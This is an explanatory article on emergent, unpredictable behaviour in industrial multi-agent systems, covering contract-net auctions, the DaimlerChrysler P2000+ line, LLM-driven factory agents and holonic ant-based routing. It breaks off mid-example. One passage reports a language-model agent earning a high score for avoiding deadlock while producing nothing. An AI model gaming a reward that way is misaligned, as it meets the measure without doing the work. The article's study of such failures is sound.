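# Unpredictable behaviour when robots, software agents and people cooperate and negotiate in industry

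## Autonomous parts, cooperation and unpredictable results

Factories, warehouses and supply chains increasingly contain parts that make their own decisions. Machines bid for work, mobile robots choose their routes, robot arms adjust to the person next to them, and programs place orders or negotiate contracts. Engineers can specify and check each part, but the whole system can still do something nobody planned. Here, a system's behaviour is unpredictable when the specifications of its parts are not enough to predict what it will do as accurately as the purpose requires. A plant manager who needs to predict next week's output to within five per cent may not need to know which machine makes which part, but a worker reaching into a robot's workspace needs to know what the robot will do in the next half second.

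### Agents in a small workshop

An agent is a software or physical component that chooses its own actions using its own, usually partial, information. Cooperation means that agents, human or artificial, act towards a shared goal. Negotiation is an exchange of offers, bids or signals to settle who does what, or on what terms. The two overlap considerably. For example, machines that belong to one firm may have no conflict of interest but still negotiate over jobs because none of them has all the data.

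A hypothetical workshop has two machines and two jobs, a bracket and a housing. Machine A is new and needs 10 minutes for the bracket and 20 for the housing. Machine B is old and needs 12 minutes for the bracket and 60 for the housing. The bracket arrives first, and its software agent asks both machines for a time and picks A, the faster one. A minute later the housing arrives. A is busy and makes no offer, so the housing's agent accepts B's offer of 60 minutes, and the housing is ready at minute 61. If the bracket had gone to B, A would have been free for the housing, and the workshop would have finished both jobs by minute 21.

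Checking the agents one at a time would reveal no fault, because each made a defensible choice. Yet the bracket's agent saved two minutes and delayed the housing by forty. If the housing waited for A, it would be ready at minute 30 instead of minute 61, but that is still nine minutes later than it could be. A rule of always waiting for the better machine will also do badly on a day when the queue at A is long.

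Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and does not appear in any part's specification. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues on networks of independent computer-controlled systems, sets a stricter test. A pattern is emergent only if explaining it requires concepts that do not exist for the parts in isolation. Deadlock passes this test, but the late housing probably does not, since a machine on its own can also be late.

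A deadlock is a standstill in which each member of a circle waits for another to move first, as when two forklifts meet nose to nose in a narrow aisle and each waits for the other to reverse. Kopetz and colleagues illustrate it with a seat reservation program. One type of process locks the payment data and then the seat data, and another type locks them in the opposite order. Processes of the same type run together without deadlock. When the two types are mixed, one process may hold the payment data and wait for the seat data while another holds the seat data and waits for the payment data, and then both wait forever. Computer scientists have been able to explain this fully since about 1970, but they still cannot predict when it will happen. If two processes request the same lock at exactly the same instant, it is impossible even in theory to predict which one the hardware will let through.

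Livelock is continued activity without progress, as when two robots keep stepping aside for each other. It can be harder to notice than a deadlock because the machines are still moving, so an alarm that detects only stopped machines will miss it.

### The contract net

The workshop's way of handing out jobs has a name and a history. In a contract net, one agent announces a task, others bid, and the announcer awards the task to the best bid. The standard description comes from Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, written at a Canadian defence laboratory for networks of computers with no central dispatcher. The agent with a task to hand out is its manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These are only roles, and one agent can hold both at once for different tasks. The exchange runs as follows:

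1. The manager announces the task. The announcement contains a short description of the work, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Agents that meet the conditions rank the task against others on offer. When an agent is idle it can bid on the one that suits it best, and its bid describes its relevant capabilities.
3. The manager ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If the deadline passes first, it can take the best bid so far, announce the task again or wait.
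4. The contractor does the work and reports the result, with interim reports on the way if the manager needs them. It may also split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager in turn.

Both sides choose each other, and Smith treats this as part of what makes the exchange a negotiation. His example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. The managers choose sensors that give good coverage of an area, while the sensors choose the nearest manager to keep communication easy, and neither side has to adopt the other's criterion.

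Smith acknowledged that the protocol has drawbacks. If bids arrive after the deadline, the manager may end up with a worse contractor than it could have had. Bids are binding and an agent may have several outstanding, so it can win several contracts at once and queue them while other agents have less to do. An urgent task can then wait behind a trivial one. The rule that caused the problem in the workshop, that only idle agents bid, is meant to save messages and to stop one agent from bidding on far more work than it can handle. Smith's extension for this case lets a manager ask busy agents to identify themselves. With it, the housing's agent would have learned that A was suitable but busy, though not for how long.

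Smith recommended the protocol for problems that break down into fairly independent subtasks, with little need for global information or synchronisation. A shop floor where jobs compete for the same few machines does not fit that description very well. Manufacturers still tried auctions on shop floors, including on an engine-parts line at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler.

### Five sources of unpredictability

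The most basic cause of unpredictable results is partial information. Each member of Smith's network acts without enough information to solve the entire problem. The bracket's agent, for example, had no information about a housing that was a minute away.

Information also arrives late. Kopetz and colleagues describe an industrial plant in which one serious fault sets off a shower of alarm messages that slows the communication channel. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time send their messages again, and the extra load slows the channel further, sometimes until it collapses. Delay also contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which orders become more variable along the supply chain from customer to factory.

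Agents can also be tightly coupled through shared space or stock. Two agents that never exchange a message still affect each other if one blocks the other's aisle or takes the last casting from a common bin. Kopetz and colleagues call such an influence a hidden channel when the agent responsible is unaware of it and the designers have left it out of their models.

When a robot and a worker learn each other's habits at the same time, each changes the behaviour the other is learning, so old observations become unreliable. *Emergent Behaviour*, a chapter on air traffic by Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), closely connects adaptation with emergence, because parts that adjust to their neighbours from local information are usually unaware of the pattern they produce together.

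Finally, an agent may contain randomness. A robot can break ties at random, and an agent whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM) can give two different answers to the same request, because such a program typically composes text by drawing each next piece from a probability distribution. The other agents use the answer as input, so a small difference can grow.

### Behaviour that nobody computed, and behaviour that nobody can compute in advance

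Anyone with the four processing times, the arrival times and the bidding rules can predict the late housing and work out minute 61 by hand. Many industrial surprises are probably also predictable, but the information is spread across different departments or suppliers' manuals and nobody puts it together.

Other behaviour is hard to calculate even when all the information is available. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result. Because there is no shortcut, the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to predict.

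Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are live. The pattern called the glider has five live cells and reappears every four steps, shifted one cell along the diagonal. One can therefore calculate, without running the game, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will move a million cells in four million steps. The R pentomino also has five live cells and follows the same rule, but it throws off debris in all directions, and Bedau sees no simple way to tell whether it will grow forever. As far as anyone knows, he writes, one has to let it play out. A system can therefore be hard to predict even when its parts are simple and the information about it is complete.

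On this definition, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate a weakly emergent system, so weak emergence doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. That standard is a little too strict for a factory, because hardly anyone proves that a plant's behaviour has no shortcut. In practice, "cannot be computed without running the system" usually means that nobody has found another way. Blom and colleagues report that Bedau later allowed for this by adding a category of behaviour that one could derive without simulation in principle but must simulate in practice.

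Bedau counts every chance event as an external condition, so an investigator with a full record of these events can still derive what happened. Before the run, that record does not exist, and one can forecast at most a range of outcomes with their probabilities.

If a result was surprising only because nobody calculated it beforehand, someone should do the calculation, and a better specification may prevent the surprise for good. If the result can only be found by running the system, engineers have to run it many times under varied conditions, in simulation or under supervision, and accept that the trials will miss some conditions.

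### Why testing the parts is not enough

Assessing the parts of a system separately can mislead, even when each assessment is sensible, as a case from aviation shows. Blom and colleagues describe a proposal for an airport where aircraft would often cross a runway in use for take-offs. An alarm would warn the air traffic controller when a departing and a crossing aircraft were on the runway together. Early assessments used fault trees and event trees, diagrams that trace how failures and events combine into an accident, and concluded that the alarm would reduce risk significantly. Analysts then simulated pilots, controllers and equipment together, with random variation in their timing, and found that the alarm reduced risk only slightly. In most situations where it gave the controller time to warn a pilot, one of the pilots had already seen the problem and started to solve it. When the pilots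 had missed the problem and time was short, the alarm often did not help either, because the alert, the radio message or somebody's reaction came too late. Both results come from models, and there is no accident record to show which is right, but testing the alarm on its own would not have revealed that its benefit might be small.

Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, asks how anyone can be confident that a system of agents will work "reasonably" in all situations. He quotes a remark that likens a system with emergent behaviour to the specification "surprise me". People use agents because they cope with situations that no one listed in advance, but this also makes them hard to test, since a tester can only try situations that someone has listed or generated. Winikoff cites a review of commercial applications in which extensive tests were mandatory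 but proved hard to carry out, partly because the agents kept behaving in ways people did not expect.

Winikoff adds that defining correct behaviour, which has to be done before any testing, is itself a problem. Suppose a delivery system is required to deliver every package eventually. This requirement is too weak, because the customer wants the package reasonably soon, but also too strong, because a key bridge may be unavailable and then no system could deliver. He named correctness proofs, model checking, testing and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) as areas for work, and said that how to balance adaptability and predictability was still an open issue.

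Little had improved ten years later. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, a paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, Rueß (2022) considers groups of people and machines that negotiate their goals and plans and adapt their actions to the result. Testers usually check the components and then the assembled system. Rueß notes that the second stage is difficult because engineers usually regard nondeterministic systems, in which the same start can lead to different outcomes, as untestable because there are too many cases. For example, ten machines with ten possible states each need a hundred tests if tested separately, but together they have ten billion combinations of states, even without considering the order of events.

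Safety standards do not solve this problem. Rueß finds that standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software assume deterministic behaviour, a clearly defined environment, a human to fall back on and no learning after deployment. Neither is a factory standard, and his paper is a research agenda with no measurements from working plants. Still, a robot that keeps adapting to its human partner would violate at least the assumption that learning stops at deployment. Rueß also distinguishes between preserving each system's properties when systems are joined and working out which new properties the combination has. Preserving existing properties is useful, but it does not show whether the combination is safe, because safety is one of the new properties.

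Because tests before deployment leave so much uncertain, Rueß recommends monitoring the system while it runs, as do Kopetz and colleagues. A monitor compares the system's actual behaviour with its intended behaviour and triggers a recovery when the two diverge. Kopetz and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the system and to check only the system's states, which is much simpler than following the processes behind them. This advice seems sound, but somebody must still decide beforehand which states count as wrong, and a monitor reacts only once a deviation has begun. The time left to recover may be minutes in a congested warehouse but only a fraction of a second with a moving robot arm.

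Analysts therefore combine several methods. A proof shows that a property holds in every case the rules allow, for instance that no job waits forever. A mathematical model represents the machines with equations and gives, say, the average wait for a given rate of arrivals. A simulation runs a simplified copy of the workshop forward in time and shows what builds up. An experiment with people measures what real operators do when they work with the system, which equations capture poorly. Model checking automatically searches the states of a formal model for one that violates a stated property, such as freedom from deadlock. Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before or during use, for ways the system could cause harm. Repeated runs start the same agents from the same situation many times to show how much the outcomes vary. Comparison with a theoretical benchmark shows how far the actual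 result (minute 61 in the workshop) falls short of the best possible one (minute 21).

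## Workpieces and machines that negotiate by auction at DaimlerChrysler

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a production system called Production 2000+, or P2000+, at its plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. In this system, unfinished cylinder heads, the castings that close off the top of an engine's cylinders, auctioned off their own machining. The system worked as a bypass to an existing high-volume line. In *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, Bussmann and Schild (2000) describe the control method, which they helped to develop, and prove two theorems about the behaviour of the line as a whole.

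### Three conveyors and three kinds of agent

On a line where every part visits the same machines in the same order, one broken machine holds up everything behind it. P2000+ had at least two machines for every step, and a pallet carrying a cylinder head could pass any machine it did not need. The line consisted of identical modules, each with a computer-controlled machine tool, three one-way conveyors, two switches and a shifting table. One conveyor fed the machine, another carried pallets past it, and the third carried them back. When a machine's feed conveyor was full, a pallet could circle on the other two and try again, so the conveyors also served as storage.

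Every workpiece, machine and switch had its own software agent, and there was no central scheduler. The workpiece's agent recorded which operations were finished and which were still due. The machine's agent controlled how many workpieces the machine took on, and the switch's agent decided which pallet to serve first and where to send it.

### One auction

The auction is a variant of the contract net in which the workpiece is the manager. Each workpiece holds an auction when it enters the line and another whenever it leaves a machine.

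1. The workpiece's agent sends a list of the due operations to every machine that can come next in the main direction of production.
2. A machine's agent bids only if the machine can perform the first operation on the list and has room for another workpiece. The bid contains the number of workpieces already at the machine and the operations it could perform in a row, starting with the first.
3. The workpiece's agent awards the job to the machine with the fewest workpieces. If two machines are level, the one that offers more operations wins. If there are no bids, the agent repeats the call.

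Suppose a cylinder head needs milling, drilling and washing. Machine X holds two workpieces and offers milling. Machine Y also holds two and offers milling and drilling. Machine Z holds four and offers all three operations. Y wins because it holds as few workpieces as X and offers more operations.

A machine's agent bids even while the machine is out of order. Bussmann and Schild justify this because the auction concerns future work, and a short breakdown is a poor guide to the machine's state when the workpiece arrives. They also see no need for auction rules that reward honest bidding, because a single authority designs all the agents and none of them would gain much from a false bid.

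These rules would not reliably have prevented the housing's delay in the two-machine workshop. The bracket's agent finds both machines empty, so a tie-break decides where the bracket goes. If it goes to A, the housing's agent then finds one workpiece at A and none at B and chooses B, and the housing is again ready only at minute 61. The bids contain the number of workpieces but no processing times. This omission probably mattered less in the plants that Bussmann and Schild had in mind, which had blocks of identical machines, because the shortest queue among identical machines usually also has the shortest wait.

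The auction settles only the workpiece's destination. At each switch, the workpiece's agent and the switch's agent agree on the next stretch of the route. If the direct exit is blocked, the switch sends the pallet on a detour and raises its priority by one, and the pallet with the highest priority always goes first. This rule is meant to prevent livelock, in which a pallet would circle for ever.

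### How a bottleneck reaches the loader

A machine's agent counts more than the workpieces waiting for the machine. It also counts those that the machine has finished but that have not yet found a next machine. Bussmann and Schild call the two groups together the machine's virtual buffer. If P_in is the number still to be processed and P_out the number finished but not yet placed, the machine has room as long as

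P_in + P_out < P_max

where P_max is a fixed limit for that machine. It should be no higher than the number of pallets that physically fit on the machine's section of conveyor.

Finished workpieces count towards a machine's limit until they move on, so trouble further down the line reduces what the machine accepts. Suppose three machines stand in a row, each with a limit of 3 and no substitute, and the third breaks down. It goes on accepting workpieces until it holds three. Workpieces finished by the second machine then get no bids and remain in its count, so it stops bidding once it also holds three. The first machine fills up in the same way. New workpieces at the loader then get no bids, and the loader stops feeding the line without having received any message about a breakdown. The row never holds more than nine workpieces, however long the repair takes. After the repair, each place that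 opens at the third machine opens one at the second, then at the first, and finally at the loader.

On the real line, where each step had a second machine, a single breakdown would usually slow the loader rather than stop it. No agent has a rule for matching the loader's speed to the slowest part of the line, so this behaviour is emergent, though the designers wanted it. Full conveyors would eventually slow the loader too, but Bussmann and Schild wanted to avoid jams, which can reduce output long after their cause has gone.

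### Two full machines

In the auction described so far, workpieces move only forwards, but factories also need to move them backwards, for instance for repair. The obvious extension, inviting machines in both directions to bid and preferring the forward ones, can cause a deadlock.

Suppose M1 comes before M2 in the main direction, and both are full, with three workpieces each. M1 has finished a workpiece that can continue only at M2, and M2 has finished one that has to go back to M1. Neither machine has room, so neither bids. Each can pass on its finished workpiece only when the other has a free place, so both wait for ever.

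Bussmann and Schild solve this by changing the bidding. A full machine's agent still bids for work the machine can do, but attaches a warning that there is no room. A workpiece's agent may accept such a bid only if no forward machine has bid and every bid it has received carries a warning. The machine must then take the workpiece despite its limit. Bussmann and Schild call this an enforcement award.

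In the example, the workpiece at M1 cannot use the exception, because M2 is a forward machine and has bid, although with a warning. The workpiece at M2 can use it and moves to M1's count, which rises to 4 while M2's falls to 2. M2 now has a free place and bids normally, so the workpiece waiting at M1 moves there and both counts return to 3. The total stays at 6 throughout, but M1 briefly has one workpiece too many, which the circular conveyors have to carry.

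### The two theorems and their conditions

In the theorem about deadlock, machine A blocks machine B if B holds a finished workpiece that could go to A if A had room. Each such blocking is represented by an arrow from A to B. Two machines are deadlocked if both lie on the same closed loop of arrows.

Bussmann and Schild prove that the auction never reaches a deadlock if two conditions hold. First, the main flow, which is the set of all forward moves, must be acyclic, so that no series of forward moves leads from a machine back to itself. Second, every backward move must either run against some forward path or lead from a machine back to itself.

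The proof shows that a closed circle of blockings cannot exist when the main flow is acyclic. A workpiece that has to go backwards can use an enforcement award and does not need to wait for room, so no backward move can be part of such a circle. The circle would therefore consist only of forward moves that lead back to the starting machine, which an acyclic main flow does not allow.

This result would be of little use if enforcement awards gradually overfilled the conveyors, a danger the other theorem addresses. A feedback loop is a chain of forward moves from a machine M0 to some later machine, closed by a backward move to M0. The loop has a single point of entry if workpieces from machines outside it can enter only at M0. If every loop that starts at M0 has this property, then the sum of the counts for M0 and all the machines in its loops never exceeds the sum of their limits. If all the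 loops in the plant have a single point of entry, the bound holds for the whole plant.

This is because an enforcement award from a machine in the loop to M0 moves a workpiece within the group, so the total stays the same. The total could then rise only if a workpiece from outside the group took the vacated place. That workpiece would have to enter the loop at a machine other than M0, which the condition rules out. M0 itself takes no ordinary award while it is at or over its limit.

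To see why the condition is essential, suppose that a machine M3 outside the loop can send workpieces directly to M2. After the enforcement award, the count is 4 at M1 and 2 at M2. If M3's workpiece takes the free place at M2, the counts become 4 and 3, a total of 7 in a group whose limits add up to 6. The next workpiece that has to return from M2 to M1 changes the counts to 5 and 2, and another arrival from M3 brings the total to 8. The total keeps rising as long as M3's workpieces keep winning the free places, although there is still no deadlock in the defined sense.

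### What the proofs leave out

Bussmann and Schild acknowledge that the auction does not guarantee fairness, which they define as every workpiece getting a machine after a finite number of rounds. A machine may keep taking newer workpieces while an older one repeatedly calls for bids. The line as a whole keeps moving, so this is not a deadlock, but one cylinder head never gets finished. They call a remedy for this an essential part of the prototype and outline two. The first gives each workpiece a budget and lets the one with the most money choose a machine, after which it pays a tax to the others that wanted the same machine. This requires a central board that displays all the bids. The second keeps a waiting queue for each machine and needs no central component.

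The theorems also don't cover physical faults. If both machines that can do a certain step break down, workpieces pile up behind them in a chain, and nothing that needs the step can move. This is not a deadlock, because the chain doesn't form a circle. The theorems don't cover a pallet that gets stuck on a switch either, because the definition of deadlock refers only to machines.

The published description also does not explain how a machine keeps to its limit when it takes part in overlapping auctions. Suppose a machine with a limit of three holds two workpieces and bids in two auctions at once. Both workpiece agents receive a count of two and no warning, so both award it the job, and it ends up with four workpieces, one more than its limit. Smith had noted a similar risk for contractors with several bids outstanding. The load theorem therefore requires the machine's agent either to reserve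 a place when it bids or to check again when it wins, but Bussmann and Schild mention neither. The consortium behind the project kept its technical details private, so the installed software may well have done one or the other.

The paper concludes with a stronger claim, that self-limitation guarantees the system never behaves chaotically. The danger it describes is that a breakdown causes a jam, which outlasts the breakdown and causes further disruptions. The load theorem protects well against overloaded conveyors, provided that every loop has a single point of entry and the limits add up to less than the conveyors can hold.

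In mathematics, however, chaos means that very small differences between two starting states grow until the two histories no longer resemble each other. A system can be chaotic in this sense even if its load is bounded. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) always gives a result between 0 and 1, yet sequences starting at 0.300 and 0.301 reach about 0.45 and 0.72 after eight steps.

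Something similar could happen to routes on the line. A cylinder head that arrives a second late may find two workpieces at one machine and three at another, instead of three and two. It then goes to a different machine, which changes the counts for the next one. To learn whether such differences grow or die out, one could run a simulation twice, delaying a single workpiece by one second in the second run, and compare the routes. Bussmann and Schild report no such experiment. Hourly output may be steady either way, but an engineer tracing a batch of faulty parts to one machine would need a record of the actual routes, because a forecast might be useless.

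### Simulation, plant and business case

Bussmann and Schild used real product types and processing times in their simulations, and took the pattern of disturbances from existing machines. A typical configuration had 36 machines in four blocks, with five to eleven identical machines in each block. In a 63-hour run that they describe as characteristic, the line averaged 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7 per cent of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. The shortfall over the whole run was about 12 workpieces out of 4,456.

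At that time, existing lines reached at most 75 per cent of their theoretical throughput. The comparison somewhat favours the auction because it is between a simulation and real factories, and a single run doesn't show how much the results vary. The authors also tried a harder case, in which each workpiece could be of a different type and the operations were spread irregularly over the machines. They judged the performance satisfactory, but the process was too complex for them to calculate the optimum, so it is unknown how far the results fell short of it.

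The plant tests agreed with the simulation, and the bypass achieved nearly the predicted throughput. DaimlerChrysler later moved the bypass to another location, added two machines and more handling equipment, and used it daily to make cylinder heads for five years, until that product was discontinued. This use exposed the design to physical faults that the theorems do not cover, but its length alone does not show how often operators had to step in.

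DaimlerChrysler never built a second P2000+ system, for reasons unrelated to unpredictable behaviour. The system's main advantage was that it could switch to almost any product, but the company would have had to pay for this flexibility upfront, and the benefit depended on changes that might never come. In practice, a line rarely makes more than two or three major variants at a time. Gantry loaders, which lift parts from machine to machine on an overhead frame, offered little flexibility but similar productivity gains, with a much cheaper transport system. Nearly all the systems DaimlerChrysler installed afterwards used gantry loaders.

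### Language models as machine agents

More recent research on shop-floor agents responds to demand for small batches and frequent product changes, where the benefits of flexibility might outweigh its drawbacks. *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system most similar to the DaimlerChrysler auction. When a workpiece needs its next machine, an agent invites bids, the available machines send descriptions of their state, and a language model reads them and recommends a machine. On standard scheduling problems, this system had the shortest total production time in 39 of 45 comparisons with simple rules. One of those rules, choosing the machine with the least work waiting, resembles the rule at DaimlerChrysler. The sequence of call, bid and award remained fixed, and the language model only chose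 the machine.

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, give language models much more to do. Their simulated factory, a copy of a small demonstration plant, has a hexagonal conveyor with six stations: a plate dispenser, two assembly stations, inspection, recycling and delivery. The product is a plate with up to five wooden blocks. They compared three arrangements. In the first, a coordinating agent runs the conveyor and gives orders to an agent at each station. In the second, the station agents message each other as equals and pass the plate along. In the third, a single agent operates everything.

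Before an agent makes a decision, one program inserts the current state of the factory into the model's instructions, and another removes physically impossible commands, such as inspecting a plate that is not in the inspection station. The second is a guardrail, a fixed rule outside the agent that blocks certain actions. The model was Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, small enough to run on one workstation. The researchers allowed it some randomness so that the agents could try different ways to solve a problem.

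They set nine tasks and ran each ten times per arrangement. The percentages are the share of runs in which the agents fulfilled the order.

| Task | Coordinator | Equals | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with one order each | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| First assembly station has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| First assembly station reports success but inserts nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
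| Conveyor segment reports success but does not move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The last three faults give no alarm, and nobody had programmed a response to them. The DaimlerChrysler auction diverts work from a machine whose queue stops moving, but its published rules include no check for a machine that reports work it has not done. In these runs, the agents often noticed the problem. In one, the single agent reasoned that the first station might be producing defective blocks and tried the other one.

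The failures were just as unplanned. With the defective blocks, the coordinator usually got stuck in a livelock, sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection. It never tried the second assembly station in these runs, which timed out after an average of 1,050 seconds. The coordinator did best on the conveyor fault because it had an overview of all the routes. The agents working as equals had to pass the same diagnosis from one to another, and they failed to do so half the time.

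Successful runs also varied in length. When a defective first assembly had to be recycled and repeated, the equals needed between 41 and 70 commands for the same order. A score of 100 per cent over ten runs does not show that a system is reliable by factory standards, because one that fails one time in four would still succeed in all ten about once in every 18 such tests. A larger model might do better. All the results come from simulation, and at most two orders were active at once, so the factory was never crowded enough to show whether the agents would block each other.

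### Whether the proof survives free dialogue

The DaimlerChrysler proofs depend on only a few of the auction's rules. Full machines must bid with a warning, refuse ordinary awards and accept an enforcement award, and workpieces may move only along the permitted routes. Neither proof uses the rule for choosing among ordinary bids. A language model or random selection could replace that rule, and both theorems would still hold as long as a conventional program enforced the others. Poor choices would only reduce throughput. The proofs could therefore apply to a system like that of Zhao and colleagues if its designers added the warnings, the limits and the enforcement award.

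*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) proposes factories in which agents discuss why a conflict arose and suggest structurally different solutions, instead of only bidding within a fixed protocol. In its example, the agents split a job between two machines because the best press is busy. Such an agreement can be sensible and still violate a condition of the proof. If two agents on the cylinder-head line agreed to send some workpieces directly to M2, they would create the second point of entry that let the total rise from 6 to 7 and 8.

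Free dialogue also makes it uncertain whether agents will follow a rule at all. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that natural language is ambiguous and that older agent systems used formal languages partly to prevent misunderstandings. An enforcement award has one meaning in the DaimlerChrysler software, whereas a natural-language message asking a machine's agent to make an exception may get a promise, a counterproposal or a refusal.

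*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how often language-model agents block each other in the dining philosophers problem. Five people sit at a round table, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat but shares each fork with a neighbour. If all five pick up the left fork at once, they wait for ever, as M1 and M2 did. When five agents acted simultaneously without talking, the rate of deadlock ranged from 25 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for agents that chose moves at random was 13 per cent. These rates include runs in which time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. All of these models now have successors.

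One round of messages did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the rate was still 87 per cent. After three rounds it was zero in 20 runs, though the agents did what they had announced only 76 per cent of the time. A rule in the instructions about which fork to pick up first also brought the rate to zero in 20 runs. Such a rule provably prevents the circle of waiting if every agent obeys it. Whether a language model will obey has to be tested, and zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

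Agents that never deadlock may still get no work done. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a companion study on the same problem, gave agents a score that included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. One model, Mistral-Small 24B, averaged 0.827 without producing a single meal. A factory that judged its agents by the absence of deadlock could likewise give high scores to agents that produce nothing.

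A more promising approach is to let the language model propose and a conventional program decide what is allowed. In *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration* (Lim and Kovalenko, 2025), a language model chooses a replacement when a machine breaks down, and a program rejects any choice outside fixed operating and safety limits. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) applies the same division outside factories. Language-model agents revise their bids for computing work over several rounds, while fixed checks enforce the hard limits. The system never committed more capacity than it had. Most of the improvement came from the extra rounds, and a smaller share came from the language model.

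Fixed limits on single machines do not catch dangerous combinations of moves. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of model checking to find them. GPT-5 writes a plan for several robots that share an assembly station. A program then checks every order of events the plan allows against safety rules, such as a rule that two robots must not perform certain actions at the same time. If it finds a sequence that breaks a rule, it returns that sequence to GPT-5, which has up to five attempts to repair the plan.

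In the smallest scenario, with two robots, the plans satisfied 50 per cent of the rules without the check and 92.5 per cent with it. With four robots, the figures were 50 and 86 per cent. The remaining violations are in plans that the model failed to repair, so a factory would have to withhold these plans and either wait or call a person. The guarantee also assumes that an expert has confirmed the formal version of each rule and that sensors can observe every relevant event.

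This kind of check has to be repeated for every new plan. Going from two robots and three parts to four robots and six parts raised the number of states to search from 170 to 14,618, and the time from 0.1 to 25 seconds. If each workpiece in the DaimlerChrysler simulation visited one machine in each of the four blocks, the line held an auction about every 13 seconds. The two times are not strictly comparable, because checking a single award would be simpler than checking a whole plan. But Bussmann and Schild had to prove their theorems only once, and later auctions needed no further checking as long as the rules and permitted routes stayed the same.

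## Factory agents that keep changing their plans

At DaimlerChrysler, the software agent for each workpiece chose only the next machine, so it could send the workpiece to a short queue that led straight to a long one. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium designed agents that forecast an order's whole route through the factory and announce it in advance. This allows better plans, but each forecast depends on the plans of all the other orders, so one change of plan can set off many more.

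### Orders, products and resources

The Leuven design is a form of holonic manufacturing. A holon, the writer Arthur Koestler's term, is something complete in itself that is also part of a larger whole. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, trace the idea to disappointing attempts in the 1980s to join automated workstations into fully computer-controlled factories. A strict hierarchy can perform well and predictably but copes badly with disturbances, while a system with no hierarchy adapts quickly but is short-sighted. In a holonic system, each part runs itself, and the higher levels advise it instead of giving orders.

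The Leuven group's general plan for such systems is PROSA, which stands for product, resource, order and staff architecture. Its holons are agents in the sense used so far:

- A resource agent controls a machine, a conveyor or another piece of equipment. It keeps the machine's schedule and answers questions such as "If this part arrived at 10:40, when would it be finished?"
- A product agent holds the recipe for one type of product, including the operations it needs and the permitted sequences.
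- An order agent looks after one particular order, finds a route for it and reserves time on the machines.
- A staff agent is optional and gives advice, for instance a schedule from a central planning program. The order agents follow the schedule unless it becomes infeasible or they find something significantly better.

### Exploring routes and booking machines

The order agents find their routes by a method borrowed from ants. In *Go to the Ant* (1997), Parunak explains how an ant colony builds efficient paths to food although no ant has a map. Ants wander at random but tend to follow scent, and they drop scent only while carrying food. The scent evaporates, so a path to an exhausted source disappears on its own.

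Holvoet and Valckenaers, in *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions*, describe three kinds of small program that play the part of the ants:

1. Feasibility ants start at the machines and travel upstream through a software model of the factory. At each point they leave a note about the operations available further on.
2. Exploration ants start from an order agent. Each one follows a possible route, asks every resource agent on it when the order would be finished, and reports the result.
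3. Intention ants follow the route that the order agent has chosen and book a time at each machine. The resource agents add these bookings to their forecasts, so the next exploration ants get better answers.

Bookings expire unless the order agent keeps renewing them. The agent also keeps exploring other routes, and it may switch if one becomes significantly better than the route it booked.

Holvoet and Valckenaers compare this with auctions that allocate each task only when the previous one is about to finish. In their view, such auctions work well when the machines are similar, but badly when a factory mixes fast single-purpose machines with flexible, expensive ones or when parts cannot travel from every machine to every other.

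The main test was a simulation of a factory that makes parts for weaving machines. A single tram carries containers between the workstations and an automated warehouse. In the real factory, every container returned to the warehouse between steps, because the company had no up-to-date forecast of whether the next machine would be free and considered direct transport too risky. When the simulated order agents could skip the warehouse, the number of tram journeys fell by 30 per cent. The average wait fell from 41 to 31 time units at one bottleneck machine and from 145 to 129 at the other, and both machines were busy slightly more of the time.

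These gains depend on forecasts that other agents can rely on. If order agents often abandon their bookings, a direct delivery may again arrive at an occupied machine.

### How one fault can move every order

Suppose twelve orders, each needing five minutes of grinding, will soon reach two identical grinding machines, A and B. Six are booked on each machine, so each is forecast to finish in 30 minutes. Then A develops a fault that takes 10 minutes to repair, and its forecast rises to 40 minutes.

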